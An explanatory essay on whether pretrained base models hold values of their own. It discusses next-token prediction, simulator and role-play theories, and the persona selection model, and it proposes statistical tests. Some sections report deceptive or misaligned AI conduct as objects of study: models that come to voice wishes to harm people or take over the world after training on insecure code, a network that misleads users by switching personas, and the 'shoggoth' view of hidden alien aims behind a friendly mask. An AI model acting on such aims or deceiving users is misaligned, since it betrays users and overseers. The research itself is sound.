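# Does a pretrained base model have values of its own?

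## What a base model is and how it produces text

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further. In pretraining, developers take a very large body of text (books, news articles, computer code, web forums) and adjust a neural network until it is good at predicting how each document continues. To make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, developers then train the same network to act as a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. If someone asks a chatbot whether lying is wrong, it answers fairly consistently because its developer trained it to. A base model will also produce text about lying, but nobody trained it towards a particular verdict, and what it writes changes a great deal with the wording and layout of the prompt. This makes it hard to say whether a base model has values of its own.

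### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list. A token is often a whole common word, and sometimes a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokenizer, turns the typed text into a sequence of tokens, each with its own number, and passes the sequence to the network. Course notes from Northeastern University show this step with a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base.

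Given any sequence of tokens, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Lying is", for example, a model might assign 0.20 to "wrong", 0.10 to "a" and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens (these figures are invented). One run of the network produces only these probabilities.

Pretraining adjusts the table. At each position in each training document, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. It then changes the network's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. Suppose that 70% of the documents with a certain opening go on to condemn a lie and 30% go on to excuse it. A model that gives condemnation a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of about 0.61. At 0.5 the penalty is 0.69, and at 0.99 it is 1.39, because the model gets a very large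 penalty on the documents that excuse the lie. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. The penalty contains no term for truth, kindness, or agreement between documents.

Getting the penalty low still takes a lot of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To predict the rest well, a network needs some way of doing long multiplication. In another example, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a short story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job that he secretly wants himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story sensibly, a network has to represent what Linda and David each want and believe, and what kind of story the writer is telling.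 The paper uses the term "persona" for a character that a model can represent in this way, whether a real person, an invented one, or a machine from fiction.

### Sampling and log-probabilities

A program produces text from the table of probabilities by sampling. It picks one token at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the end of the sequence, runs the network again, and repeats. Each completion is one random draw from a very large set of possible ones, so running the same prompt twice can produce texts that contradict each other.

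Most programs also have a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. For example, the next word might have a 60% chance of excusing a lie and a 40% chance of condemning it. A temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged, 0.5 shifts them to about 69% and 31%, and at 0 the program always picks the word that excuses the lie. A researcher who ran the prompt a hundred times at temperature 0 would get the same verdict every time and could easily mistake it for a firm opinion, even though the original probabilities were fairly close.

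It is often better to read the probabilities directly than to draw a token from them. Researchers usually work with log-probabilities, the logarithms of these numbers, because the probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. If "wrong" has a probability of 0.20 after "Lying is", and a full stop has a probability of 0.5 after that, the log-probabilities are −1.61 and −0.69. They add up to −2.30, which is a probability of 0.10 for the whole continuation. Multiple-choice tests often use a short version of this. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), for instance, scored 12,032 exam questions by running the network once per question and taking the answer letter with the highest score, so the models wrote no text.

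Log-probabilities can also mislead. Longer answers get lower totals because they have more tokens, and a view that people phrase in many ways ("wrong", "bad", "a sin") has its probability split among those phrasings. A more basic problem is that a log-probability measures how probable a piece of text is under the model in a given context. In a document by a strict moralist, a high probability for "wrong" is a good prediction of what the moralist would write, not evidence of the model's own values.

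Marks and his co-authors wrote a prompt in which a user offers one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and they stopped the text just before the result. One task was among those that the post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers (working out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice), and the other was among those it least prefers (planning how to poison a city's water supply). The post-trained model continued with the side of the coin that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the prompt, it still leaned towards the preferred task, while the base model it was trained from typically gave each side about 50%. A good predictor of coin flips should do the same, so the result fits a base model with no preference between the tasks. It is weaker evidence that the base model has no leanings of any kind, since a text about a fair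 coin leaves little room for them to show.

### Base models and post-trained models

Post-training starts from the finished base model. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the process for GPT-3. Hired workers wrote examples of good responses to customers' prompts and ranked several of the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then used its predictions as a reward in further training of GPT-3. The workers preferred the responses of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the GPT-3 base model with 175 billion. But this training used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, and OpenAI thought of it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. Post-training has grown a great deal since 2022, so that share is a poor guide to newer models.

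The extra training mainly gives the model a fixed role to write. The developer formats every exchange as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and trains the model on the Assistant's turns. The dialogue format, known as a chat template, uses special tokens to mark where a system message, a user's message or a response begins and ends. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that these markers are needed because pretraining uses raw text, and a model that follows instructions has to tell these pieces apart.

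A base model may be unable to use chat-formatting markers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. The researchers had to put a plain-text instruction ("Answer the following question") before each question instead. They then compared the base model's answers to questions that invite introspection with those of the post-trained version. The word "experience" appeared in 15% of the base model's answers and 35% of the post-trained model's, while "philosophy" appeared in under 9% and 34%, respectively. Some of that gap may come from the different prompts, as the paper notes, so it can't all be attributed to post-training.

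Training as an Assistant also makes a model somewhat worse at predicting text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that the perplexity of Llama-7B-Chat was more than 4 points higher than its base model's, and that the perplexity of OLMo-7B-DPO, another post-trained model, was almost 3 points higher than its base model's. The Llama base model was better at predicting text such as source attributions and archival formatting, which show what sort of document one is reading. The post-trained versions were better at predicting conversational phrases.

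Base models and chat models overlap in practice. PLaMo 2, a language model from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, was pretrained partly on question-answering data formatted with the same special separator token that its chat format later used. According to the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), it had some chat ability before post-training began. Records of earlier chatbots also appear in newer training text. A recent base model may therefore write something like an Assistant when the prompt looks like a chat, and a researcher who finds assistant-like opinions in it should check whether they came from such data.

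A base model can act as a crude assistant without further training if its prompt is a document in which an assistant speaks next. Marks and his co-authors mention a 2021 prompt by Askell and colleagues that opened with fourteen earlier conversations in which the Assistant was helpful, so that another helpful answer was the likely continuation. A base model can just as well write the user's turn, because nothing in it ties it to either side of the exchange. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), the researchers gave base models a conversation between a person and a chatbot, ending the prompt with the label for the person, and the models wrote the person's next message.

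### Framing and the implied author

A base model can continue a bare request, which has no labels, in odd ways. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, given "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old", might well write similar requests. This is a reasonable continuation, since such a line could easily come from a list of exercises.

The best-known example of this comes from a post-trained model run without its chat format. Marks and his co-authors gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" with nothing around it. Instead of writing a poem, the model closed a quotation mark and some brackets, then wrote several lines of settings that name the programming language as Python 3, as though the sentence were text stored in a Jupyter notebook (a file format that mixes code with notes). The model was continuing a document, with the request as evidence of what kind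 of file it was, and the most likely kind contained no poem. Marks and his co-authors say that post-trained models generally behave much like base models when the chat format is missing, though they report this from experience and give no counts.

A prompt's framing is everything in it apart from the question itself, including the wording, the layout, the kind of document, and who seems to be speaking. Framing can affect accuracy as well as tone. *Programs-of-Layers* tested six models on the same 200 maths problems with and without the chat template, and all six were less accurate with it. If framing can change how well a model does maths, it can surely change what the model writes about right and wrong.

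The question "Is it wrong to lie to a dying person?", asked in three settings, illustrates this. The example is made up rather than taken from a model's output.

In the first setting it is the title of a forum thread. The poster explains that her grandmother asks every evening when her son is coming to visit, that the son died in the spring, and that the family keeps telling her he is travelling. The prompt ends with another member's username and a colon, which is how the Reddit prompts in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models* indicate who speaks next. Replies to a post like this are usually short and personal. Most would tell the poster she is being kind, a few would scold her, and some would talk about their own grandmothers instead of answering the question.

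In the second setting, a preacher asks a congregation the question just after a reading about truthfulness. A preacher who asks this will go on to answer it with scripture, and will probably favor honesty, with some mercy for the family at the bedside.

In the third document, it is question 3 of an ethics exam, with the instruction "Discuss with reference to Kant. 25 marks." The most likely next line is question 4, and the document contains no verdict. If the heading were "Specimen answers", the next line would begin an essay that sets out two positions and reaches a careful conclusion.

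A good predictor should write something different in each case, because pretraining penalized the model for mispredicting real threads, sermons and exam papers, which continue in different ways. A model that gave the same verdict in all three would predict at least two of them badly. What changes between the settings is the implied author, the writer whom the text so far suggests and whose next words the model is predicting. So when a base model excuses the lie in one setting and condemns it in another, this isn't evidence that it is confused or has changed its mind. The network could still have leanings. Many continuations are plausible within each setting, and a network could tilt all of them slightly in one direction, for example by making both forum replies and sermons more forgiving than real ones. To find such a tilt, a researcher would have to compare the model's outputs with real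 documents as well as with each other.

Even the barest prompt has some framing, as the notebook shows. A base model's default completions are what it writes when the prompt says little about the document or its author, and they are where people most often look for the model's own values. There are three main ways to read them. The average reading is that default completions reflect the overall balance of the training text and express nobody's values. The mixture reading is that a base model holds many personas and each text it writes follows one or a few of them, so any values in the text belong to those personas. This is close to the view of a base model as a simulator of writers. The disposition reading is that the network leans the same way in the thread, the sermon and the exam paper, and that this lean belongs to the network itself.

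## Arguments over who holds the values in a base model's text

Experiments can help to choose between the average, mixture and disposition readings only if people agree on what would count as a value of the network itself, and they don't. Most researchers who have written about this since 2022 attribute values to the characters in a model's text, and either deny that the network has values or advise against saying that it does. Their reasons differ, and some of their conclusions go further than their arguments support.

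### Models of authors

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) built a small version of the problem, using an imaginary encyclopedia whose authors disagree about the facts. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Each type writes a third of the articles, and each article has a single author, who writes only what that author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them, without labels showing who wrote what.

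The network's articles expressed different views. Of the articles Andreas sampled from it, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. But the network had learned to distinguish the types of author. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state of the A-type articles, 89% of what it wrote was A-type and the rest was O-type.

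Andreas concludes that the network as a whole isn't an agent with beliefs, since it can contradict itself from one article to the next. He attributes beliefs only to the individual authors it models in context. In a footnote, he adds that if the people who wrote the training text hold incompatible beliefs, we shouldn't expect the whole network to encode a belief about any proposition.

He makes a similar case for attitudes and aims. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When they fixed the neuron at a high or low value, the network wrote reviews with the matching sentiment. The neuron worked something like a dial for approval, which the preceding text normally set. Lin and colleagues asked language models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With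 an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, about 38% of the answers were true. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave any information about the test questions. A measure of how much these models "value honesty" would therefore have depended on who seemed to be writing.

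This is good evidence that a network can represent its authors' views without adopting any of them. But the footnote is too strong. If "cats are mammals" belongs to both the A set and the B set, every author believes it, and the network will write it in every kind of article. Human authors also agree on a lot. Very few documents of any genre approve of torturing children, so a base model will condemn it in almost any setting. We can't use the toy encyclopedia to decide whether to call this a value of the network or a value that all of its authors happen to share, because Andreas was interested only in the statements on which they differ.

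He also accepts that language models can have beliefs and goals in some sense. When a model simulates goal-directed behavior, he says, it has beliefs and goals in the same sense as a robot's planning software. This is a modest sense, and the model has these beliefs and goals only while the context calls for that behavior.

### Simulators and role play

In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) calls the network a simulator and its characters simulacra. Janus compares the network to the laws of physics. The same laws apply to rocks and to people with opposite aims, and nobody attributes those people's aims to the laws.

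Before GPT-3, people who worried about advanced AI mostly had in mind systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for achieving something. In those systems, the trained network is the agent. With a base model, janus argues, the agents are the characters in the text, and the network that writes them is separate. The network can write two characters with opposite goals in the same scene. It can put obstacles in a character's way if the story calls for them, and it drops the character when the scene changes. So there is a clear sense in which the network doesn't share its characters' goals.

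The general version of this claim is janus's prediction orthogonality thesis. A model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill at reaching them, up to the limit of the model's own ability. The thesis follows from the assumptions that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal and that agents are in principle predictable.

The thesis is about what a network *can* write, though, and a network that can write many characters could still have values of its own. A novelist can write a convincing bigot and a convincing saint and still have opinions. To show that the network is neutral, janus has to argue that any lean away from the training text would raise the pretraining loss. This holds for a perfect predictor, and janus includes that condition, calling GPT a simulator "insofar as it is inner-aligned" (meaning that the network does what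 its training rewarded). Real networks make mistakes, and those mistakes could mostly lean the same way instead of cancelling out.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, take the denial further. They write about chatbots but say their focus is the base model. Their main example is the game of twenty questions, in which someone asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the model just gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits. If the guesser then regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, which couldn't happen if it had chosen one at the start.

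Shanahan and colleagues think that a base model never commits to one character. A range of characters remains possible, and each line of text narrows it. They say a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator (the base model together with the sampling program and the interface) has no agency and no beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions". They apply this to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to write threats or abuse. In their view, a jailbreak shows only that a network trained on the full range of human behavior can write unpleasant characters. It doesn't reveal what the model is really like underneath, as people often think, because the base model has no "true authentic voice".

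The game shows that the model made no choice in advance, but the model could still have leanings. If someone regenerated the last reply a hundred times and got "elephant" sixty times, the model would lean towards elephants even though it never had one in mind. Another model given the same questions and answers might lean towards horses. Values could be like this. A base model might start each document with no moral outlook and still tend to drift towards the same one each time. Shanahan and colleagues don't test for this. They also present role play as a way of using ordinary psychological words without treating the system as a person, so their denial is partly advice about vocabulary.

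Researchers sometimes cite Jan Kulveit's *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology* (2024) for the same denial, but his claim is weaker. He divides a model such as Claude into a surface layer of reflex-like responses, a character layer, and a predictive ground layer, which models everything from politicians' speeches to the output of a computer terminal. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, quotes him as writing that the ground layer "does not care or have values", but Kulveit's sentence continues "the same way as the characters do", which leaves room for the ground layer to have values in some other way.

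He takes seriously the possibility that the ground layer could notice its own presence in the text it processes, and then develop an implicit drive to change the world that would be much harder to understand than a character's motives. It would be like the player in a role-playing game, who decides what the character notices. He hopes that the ground layers of current models aren't players of this kind, or at least aren't fully awake ones. He bases this on his impressions from long conversations with post-trained models, mainly Claude, which also helped him write the post. He gives no measurements, and he warns that such theories can be self-fulfilling because models are so good at acting out descriptions of themselves. His account is therefore a reason to look for a drive in the network, but hardly evidence that one exists.

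### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues call their 2026 version of this idea the persona selection model. They credit the idea to others, including Andreas, janus, Shanahan and colleagues, and the blogger nostalgebraist, whose essay "the void" appeared in 2025. In their account, a network learns to simulate many personas during pretraining. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and people who use the chatbot are mainly interacting with that character.

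The account of how post-training works makes this more than a metaphor. On that account, the network has something like a set of hypotheses about what sort of character the Assistant is. When developers train it to give a certain response to a prompt, hypotheses that predicted the response gain weight and the others lose it, roughly as in Bayes' rule.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Before training, the network gives a 90% probability to the Assistant being a competent programmer, 9% to its being a careless one, and 1% to its being a malicious one. Developers then train it on a piece of code with a security hole. A competent programmer would write such code 1% of the time, a careless one 30% of the time, and a malicious one 60% of the time. Multiplying each pair of figures and rescaling the results to total 100% gives about 21% for competent, 64% for careless and 14% for malicious.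 Carelessness is now the most likely explanation, but malice is fourteen times as likely as before. A second such example raises the probability of malice to about 31%.

Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. The persona selection model would explain this strange result. It also predicts that the effect should go away if the user in the training prompts asks for insecure code, because a helpful programmer would then write it too. Other researchers changed the prompts in this way, and the effect went away.

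A skeptic could object that the theory would have survived the opposite result. Most insecure code comes from careless people, so if the models had remained harmless, someone could have said that they had learned to play a careless programmer. The calculation above partly answers this objection, because the theory predicts an increase in malice compared with the model before the extra training, which is compatible with malice remaining rare. But the size of the increase depends on figures that nobody has measured. The experiments also use post-trained models, so they are only indirect evidence about base models. They suggest that the malicious character existed before the training on insecure code, as the mixture reading claims.

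Marks and colleagues think that it "may be fraught" to attribute beliefs, goals or values to a network, but that it makes sense to attribute them to characters in the text the network writes. In the story about Linda and David, saying that David wants the senior job helps a reader predict that he will write Linda a bad reference, without supposing that the network wants a job. They treat the Assistant the same way. If the Assistant prefers not to help with harmful requests, we can predict that it will also prefer not to be retrained to help with them. This position is more modest than Shanahan and colleagues', because it only warns against attributing values to the network.

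### From operating system to shoggoth

The persona selection model leaves open whether there is any agency outside the personas, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. They use agency to mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred outcome.

On the operating system view, the network is a neutral engine that runs the simulation, and any goal the Assistant pursues belongs to the Assistant. In a looser version, post-training can also add simple machinery, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, but this machinery isn't an agent.

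The shoggoth view, at the other end of the spectrum, holds that the network has its own aims, which may be quite alien, and that it plays the Assistant because doing so serves them and could in principle stop. The view is named after a tentacled monster, often drawn wearing a friendly mask to represent a language model.

The router view is in between. Suppose a company trains a model to keep people chatting for as long as possible. The network might learn to switch between personas until it finds one the user likes. None of those personas would want to keep the user chatting, but the system as a whole would behave as though it wanted to. Marks and colleagues give a similar example about lying. A network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who only knows about events up to 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024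 Olympics. It could learn to do this by writing as Alice most of the time and as Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The user would be misled even though neither character lied.

The network might also simulate other characters between itself and the Assistant. One could be an actor who plays the Assistant but distorts the part for their own reasons. Another could be an author whose story takes the Assistant somewhere unpleasant, as a decent character in a novel can be corrupted without ever planning it.

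Marks and colleagues don't know which view is right, but they lean towards thinking that personas explain a lot. They reason that a network that has learned to simulate goal-directed people can produce a good Assistant by reusing that ability, which is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. They also find it plausible that personas will explain less as companies do more post-training.

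Almost all of these arguments are about post-trained models. For base models, Marks and colleagues treat the operating system view as the usual one, and the base model's even split in their coin-flip experiment fits it. Only in a footnote do they mention what they call especially extreme views, on which a pretrained model is already an agent that uses a predictive model for its own ends, so that even the predictor is a mask. They set these views aside without arguing against them.

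Neither low prediction error nor varied output can refute the extreme view, that the text comes from an agent with aims of its own. An agent that predicted well for ulterior motives would get the same penalty as a network that merely predicted well, and it would vary its output in order to predict well. The best argument against the view is that nothing in pretraining would produce such an agent. Reinforcement learning can teach a network with no prior training to pursue a goal, as it did with chess and Go, because the network's moves affect whether it wins. In pretraining the text is already fixed, so the network isn't rewarded for influencing anything. An agent with other aims would need extra machinery that did nothing to reduce the penalty. This makes the extreme view unlikely but not impossible. Since it and its rivals imply the same text in ordinary conditions, evidence for it would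 probably have to come from inside the network or from unusual situations.

### The case for crediting the network with values

The argument that the network itself holds the values starts from what it takes for anything to have a value. Two well-known families of theory in philosophy of mind require less than many people expect.

On dispositional accounts, valuing something means tending to act and respond in certain ways. Someone who values honesty tends to tell the truth when a lie would be easier, to notice other people's lies, and to regret their own. Having enough of these tendencies is all it takes to value honesty. On interpretationist accounts, associated above all with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them reliably predicts what it will do. The standard example is a chess program. The easiest way to predict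 its next move is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for a good move.

Neither account depends on what the system is made of or how it came about. If they are right, we can't conclude that a base model lacks values just because it is a predictor, so we have to look at how it behaves.

Interpretationism gives less support to the view that the network has values than it first seems to. To predict how a base model will continue a sermon on lying, it helps to assume that the preacher values truthfulness. Assuming that the network values something too doesn't improve the prediction. The philosopher David Chalmers made much the same point soon after GPT-3 came out, in a remark that janus quotes. He compared GPT-3 to a chameleon, or to an engine that can drive many different agents, and suggested that we should perhaps assess those agents for agency and consciousness.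 But interpretationism would support attributing values to the network if its sermons, forum replies and exam answers were all a little more forgiving than real ones, because knowing this would improve our predictions even after we had taken each author into account.

Andreas gives a similar but more technical definition. He defines a desire as a part of an agent's state that doesn't depend on what the agent has observed but has high mutual information with its actions, which means that knowing one tells you a lot about the other. He has in mind the desires of simulated authors. For the network as a whole, the part that doesn't depend on the prompt is its parameters. Something that never varies has no mutual information with anything, and the parameters never vary within one network, so the definition only works if we compare different networks. If two base models get the same prompts and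 one always writes more forgiving text, then you can predict which text to expect from something in their parameters.

The disposition reading may be too generous. A weather program that forecasts too much rain at every station also has a lean built into its parameters that affects all its output, but nobody would say it wants rain. The steady lean that the disposition reading claims therefore isn't enough for a value by ordinary standards. Defenders of dispositional accounts can agree, because they require a coherent pattern of tendencies and the weather program has only one. A base model whose only tendency was a forgiving tone wouldn't meet that requirement either.

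### Whether predicting well is a value

Someone might argue that base models have one value, predicting the next token well, and that they hold it in every text they write, whoever the implied author is.

This confuses how a network came about with what it does. Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that describing a language model by its training objective identifies the pressure that produced the model but doesn't describe the resulting system. Training reduced prediction error by adjusting the network, but it doesn't follow that the finished network represents prediction error or does anything in order to reduce it.

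The long texts a base model writes are one way to check whether it cares about predicting well. Each token it writes becomes part of the prompt for the next, so the model has some control over how predictable its future input will be. An agent that cared about predicting well could write the same word forever, which would make every later prediction right. Good base models don't generally do this. As janus points out, a network never writes its own input during pretraining, so training gives it no direct incentive to control that input.

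Base models sometimes get stuck repeating a sentence, especially at low temperatures. Once a document contains the same line three times, a fourth is a reasonable prediction, and each repetition makes the next one more likely. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model has a taste for predictable text.

Perhaps we should count prediction as a value, in the thin sense in which a chess program values winning, but that would tell us very little about what else a base model values. Excusing a lie in a forum thread and condemning it in a sermon can both be good predictions, so a commitment to predicting well implies no view about lying, or any other moral or political view. A consistent view about lying in a base model would need another explanation.

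### Four tests of having a value

These arguments suggest four tests of whether a value belongs to the network. The value should persist when the framing changes in ways irrelevant to it, fit with the network's other choices, and guide action. The character that the network is writing also shouldn't fully explain it.

Almost everyone accepts the framing test in some form. Andreas relies on it when he argues that his network can't be an agent because its articles contradict each other. It is also a natural requirement for a dispositional account, since a tendency that disappears when you rephrase a question is hardly a tendency. But it is hard to say which changes are irrelevant, because a good predictor ought to respond to anything that suggests a different author. A fair version of the test therefore has two parts. One changes details that give no information about the author, such as which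 of two options comes first. The other changes the author and checks whether the model's text differs in the same direction from what each author would really write. Only people who hold the extreme view have reason to reject a negative result, because they think a hidden agent would vary its text in order to predict well.

The test of whether a value fits with someone's other choices matters most to interpretationists, who attribute beliefs and desires as a set. Someone who says honesty comes first but prefers a flattering reference to an accurate one doesn't have the value they claim. This test is easy to misapply to a base model, because earlier answers in a document imply an author, and later answers tend to agree with that author. In the toy encyclopedia, a network with no view of its own wrote A-type articles that were consistent throughout. Consistency is therefore evidence that the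 network itself holds a value only if it extends across separate documents that don't share an author.

A value should also affect what happens. The weather program fails this test because it forecasts rain but does nothing to bring it about. Marks and colleagues define agency partly as acting towards preferred outcomes, so the router and shoggoth views depend on this test. Dispositional accounts also give action a central place. Shanahan and colleagues say that a dialogue agent acts but doesn't act *for itself*. They concede that this distinction starts to look a little moot once the role play has real effects, for example through email.

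Base models mostly write text, so it isn't obvious what would count as an action. One possibility is to look at what happens in the text and ignore what its characters assert. A researcher could have a base model write both sides of hundreds of negotiations and check whether the honest party does better than in comparable real ones. An essay praising honesty might only reflect its author's opinions, but if honest characters consistently came out ahead across stories with very different authors, that would mean something was influencing events.

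It remains to ask whether the character explains everything. To test this, a researcher would estimate what the implied author would write and see what is left over. The estimate has to cover a story's author as well as its characters, since a story can favor honest people because its author does. janus and Shanahan and colleagues need this test because they locate all the values in the characters, and Marks and colleagues' rule depends on the same distinction. Nguyen found a remainder of this kind in post-trained models, which leaned towards harmless tasks even when predicting the user's words, whereas base models showed little or no such lean. But Nguyen doesn't think this settles whether the Assistant's character has spread into the model's picture of the user or post-training has changed the predictor itself.

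Defenders of dispositional accounts have a good reason to reject this last test. A person's honesty is still their own even if their parents and school fully explain it. Likewise, if a base model condemns torture in every genre and under every implied author, they can say that the network has the value and that its authors are only the source. Supporters of the simulator view would reply that a person's honesty lasts from one situation to the next, whereas each character's values last only as long as the document. But the condemnation of torture continues in the next document, because the next author shares it. For values that nearly all human writers hold, the two sides could therefore agree about everything the model will write and still disagree about whose values they are. For values on which writers differ, such as whether to lie to a dying person, they disagree about whether the model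 still leans one way once the author is taken into account, which can be measured.

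## Average, mixture or disposition: what each reading predicts

To measure whether a base model leans one way beyond what its implied authors would write, a researcher first needs to know what a model without that lean would write. A short formula from probability theory gives this baseline. It also puts the average, mixture and disposition readings in a common form, so readers can calculate where they differ.

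### The mixture formula

Suppose that a base model has to continue some text, which we can call the context. Many different authors could have written the context, and z stands for any one of them. On the mixture reading,

p(text | context) = Σ_z p(z | context) × p(text | z, context)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ_z means "add up over every z". The factor p(z | context) is the probability that author z wrote the context. The other factor is the probability that author z would then write the continuation. The model's probability for a continuation is therefore an average over authors, weighted by how likely each one is to have written the context.

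The weight on each possible author changes as the text grows. Andreas gives the example of a sentence that mentions the best evidence that rutabagas are something, with the next word not yet chosen. Almost anyone might write that, so no author has much weight. If the sampling program happens to draw "sentient" next, most of the weight moves to the few people who believe that vegetables have minds, and the model has to predict what else such people believe. His toy encyclopedia uses the same formula, with equal weights for its three types of author.

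Real models follow the formula only approximately. In one sample that Andreas quotes, a post-trained version of GPT-3 wrote that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that she always made it for them when they were a child. A mixture of sensible authors would be unlikely to produce that contradiction, however the authors were weighted.

What z includes also matters. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, by Kang and colleagues, uses z for a speaker in a particular state, including passing emotions as well as beliefs and goals. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define a persona more narrowly, as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still be one persona if their values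 stay the same. The narrower definition suits questions about values better, because two harsh verdicts in one forum comment may only show that its author was in a bad mood.

### How well the formula describes base models

Kang and colleagues use the formula to argue that base models simulate people better than chatbots do. Companies often test a chatbot by having another language model play its user, usually a post-trained model given a description of that user. Kang and colleagues argue that a base model should do better because pretraining fits it to human writing. They call such a model a persona mixture model.

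The formula also explains why a base model that writes a user's dialogue twice from the same prompt can produce two different users. If the prompt gives only a few traits, the users may differ in everything it left open. Kang and colleagues don't count this as an error, because many people share those traits and each run picks out a different person.

The study compared seven base models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, with post-trained versions of the same models. The conversations came from five collections, including Reddit threads, people's chats with AI systems, and dialogues in which one person helps another plan a trip. For each conversation, each model wrote the next turn of one of the people eight times.

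A perfectly calibrated model would predict human replies exactly as well, on average, as its own. On Reddit, the base models had perplexities of about 11 to 15 on the human replies and 16 to 23 on their own. For the post-trained models, the ranges were 13 to 130 on the human replies and 3 to 10 on their own, so they predicted their own writing very well and human writing often poorly. Kang and colleagues describe the base models as near parity, which overstates the match a little. The remaining gap suggests that base models spread their probability more widely than Reddit users do.

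They also compared whole sets of replies using MAUVE, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when model and human texts are more alike. On Reddit, the base models scored about 0.96 and the post-trained ones between 0.41 and 0.90. The base models' replies also varied more. Of the eight replies a base model wrote for a Reddit thread, a little over six were effectively distinct in meaning, compared with three to five for the post-trained models. The base models' MAUVE scores were lower on dialogues with a practical task, at 0.62 to 0.71 on a set of booking conversations and 0.46 to 0.64 on trip planning. On the booking conversations, the post-trained Qwen2.5 models scored slightly higher than their base versions.

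In one trip-planning example, a person had a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and their helper opened by asking how they were. The person replied that they were fine, and so did the base model. The post-trained model gave the same answer but immediately added a request for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. To address the weaknesses of both kinds of model, Kang and colleagues propose a tandem in which a base model writes several replies and a post-trained model chooses one without changing it.

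These results are good evidence that base models reproduce the variety of human writing, but they don't show which of the three readings is right about values. Most of the tests score one reply at a time, and one reply rarely contains more than one moral verdict. Kang and colleagues didn't check whether a model that excuses one lie goes on to excuse another in the same document.

### One question and two questions

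An example with invented numbers shows why that check matters. Suppose a prompt gives no clue to its author and ends by asking whether it is acceptable to lie to a dying person, and only two types of author write such documents. Type A authors have a weight of 0.7 and say yes 90% of the time. Type B authors have a weight of 0.3 and say yes 10% of the time. The formula gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so the model outputs yes 66% of the time.

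On the average reading, the model doesn't keep track of authors and answers yes at the overall rate in the training text, which is also 66%. A thousand separate documents with one answer each would contain about 660 yeses on either reading, so no number of single answers can distinguish the two.

Suppose the same document also asks whether it is acceptable to lie to a grieving child, and that A and B are each as likely to say yes to this question as to the first. On the mixture reading, one author answers both questions. A says yes twice with a probability of 0.81 and B with a probability of 0.01, so the model says yes twice with a probability of 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.57. On the average reading, the answers are independent, so the probability is 0.66 × 0.66, or about 0.44. A couple of hundred documents would be enough to tell 57% from 44%.

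The readings also differ in what they predict after the model has answered once. On the mixture reading, a yes raises A's weight from 0.7 to 0.63 / 0.66, about 0.95, because A is much more likely to say yes, and the probability of another yes rises to 86%. A no lowers A's weight to about 0.21, and the probability of a yes falls to 26%. On the average reading, the probability of a yes stays at 66% whatever the model has just answered.

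Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) argue in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that, for any sequence of yes-or-no outcomes, the spread of hidden sources behind a model's predictions can be recovered from whole sequences the model writes, but not from its predictions of the next outcome alone.

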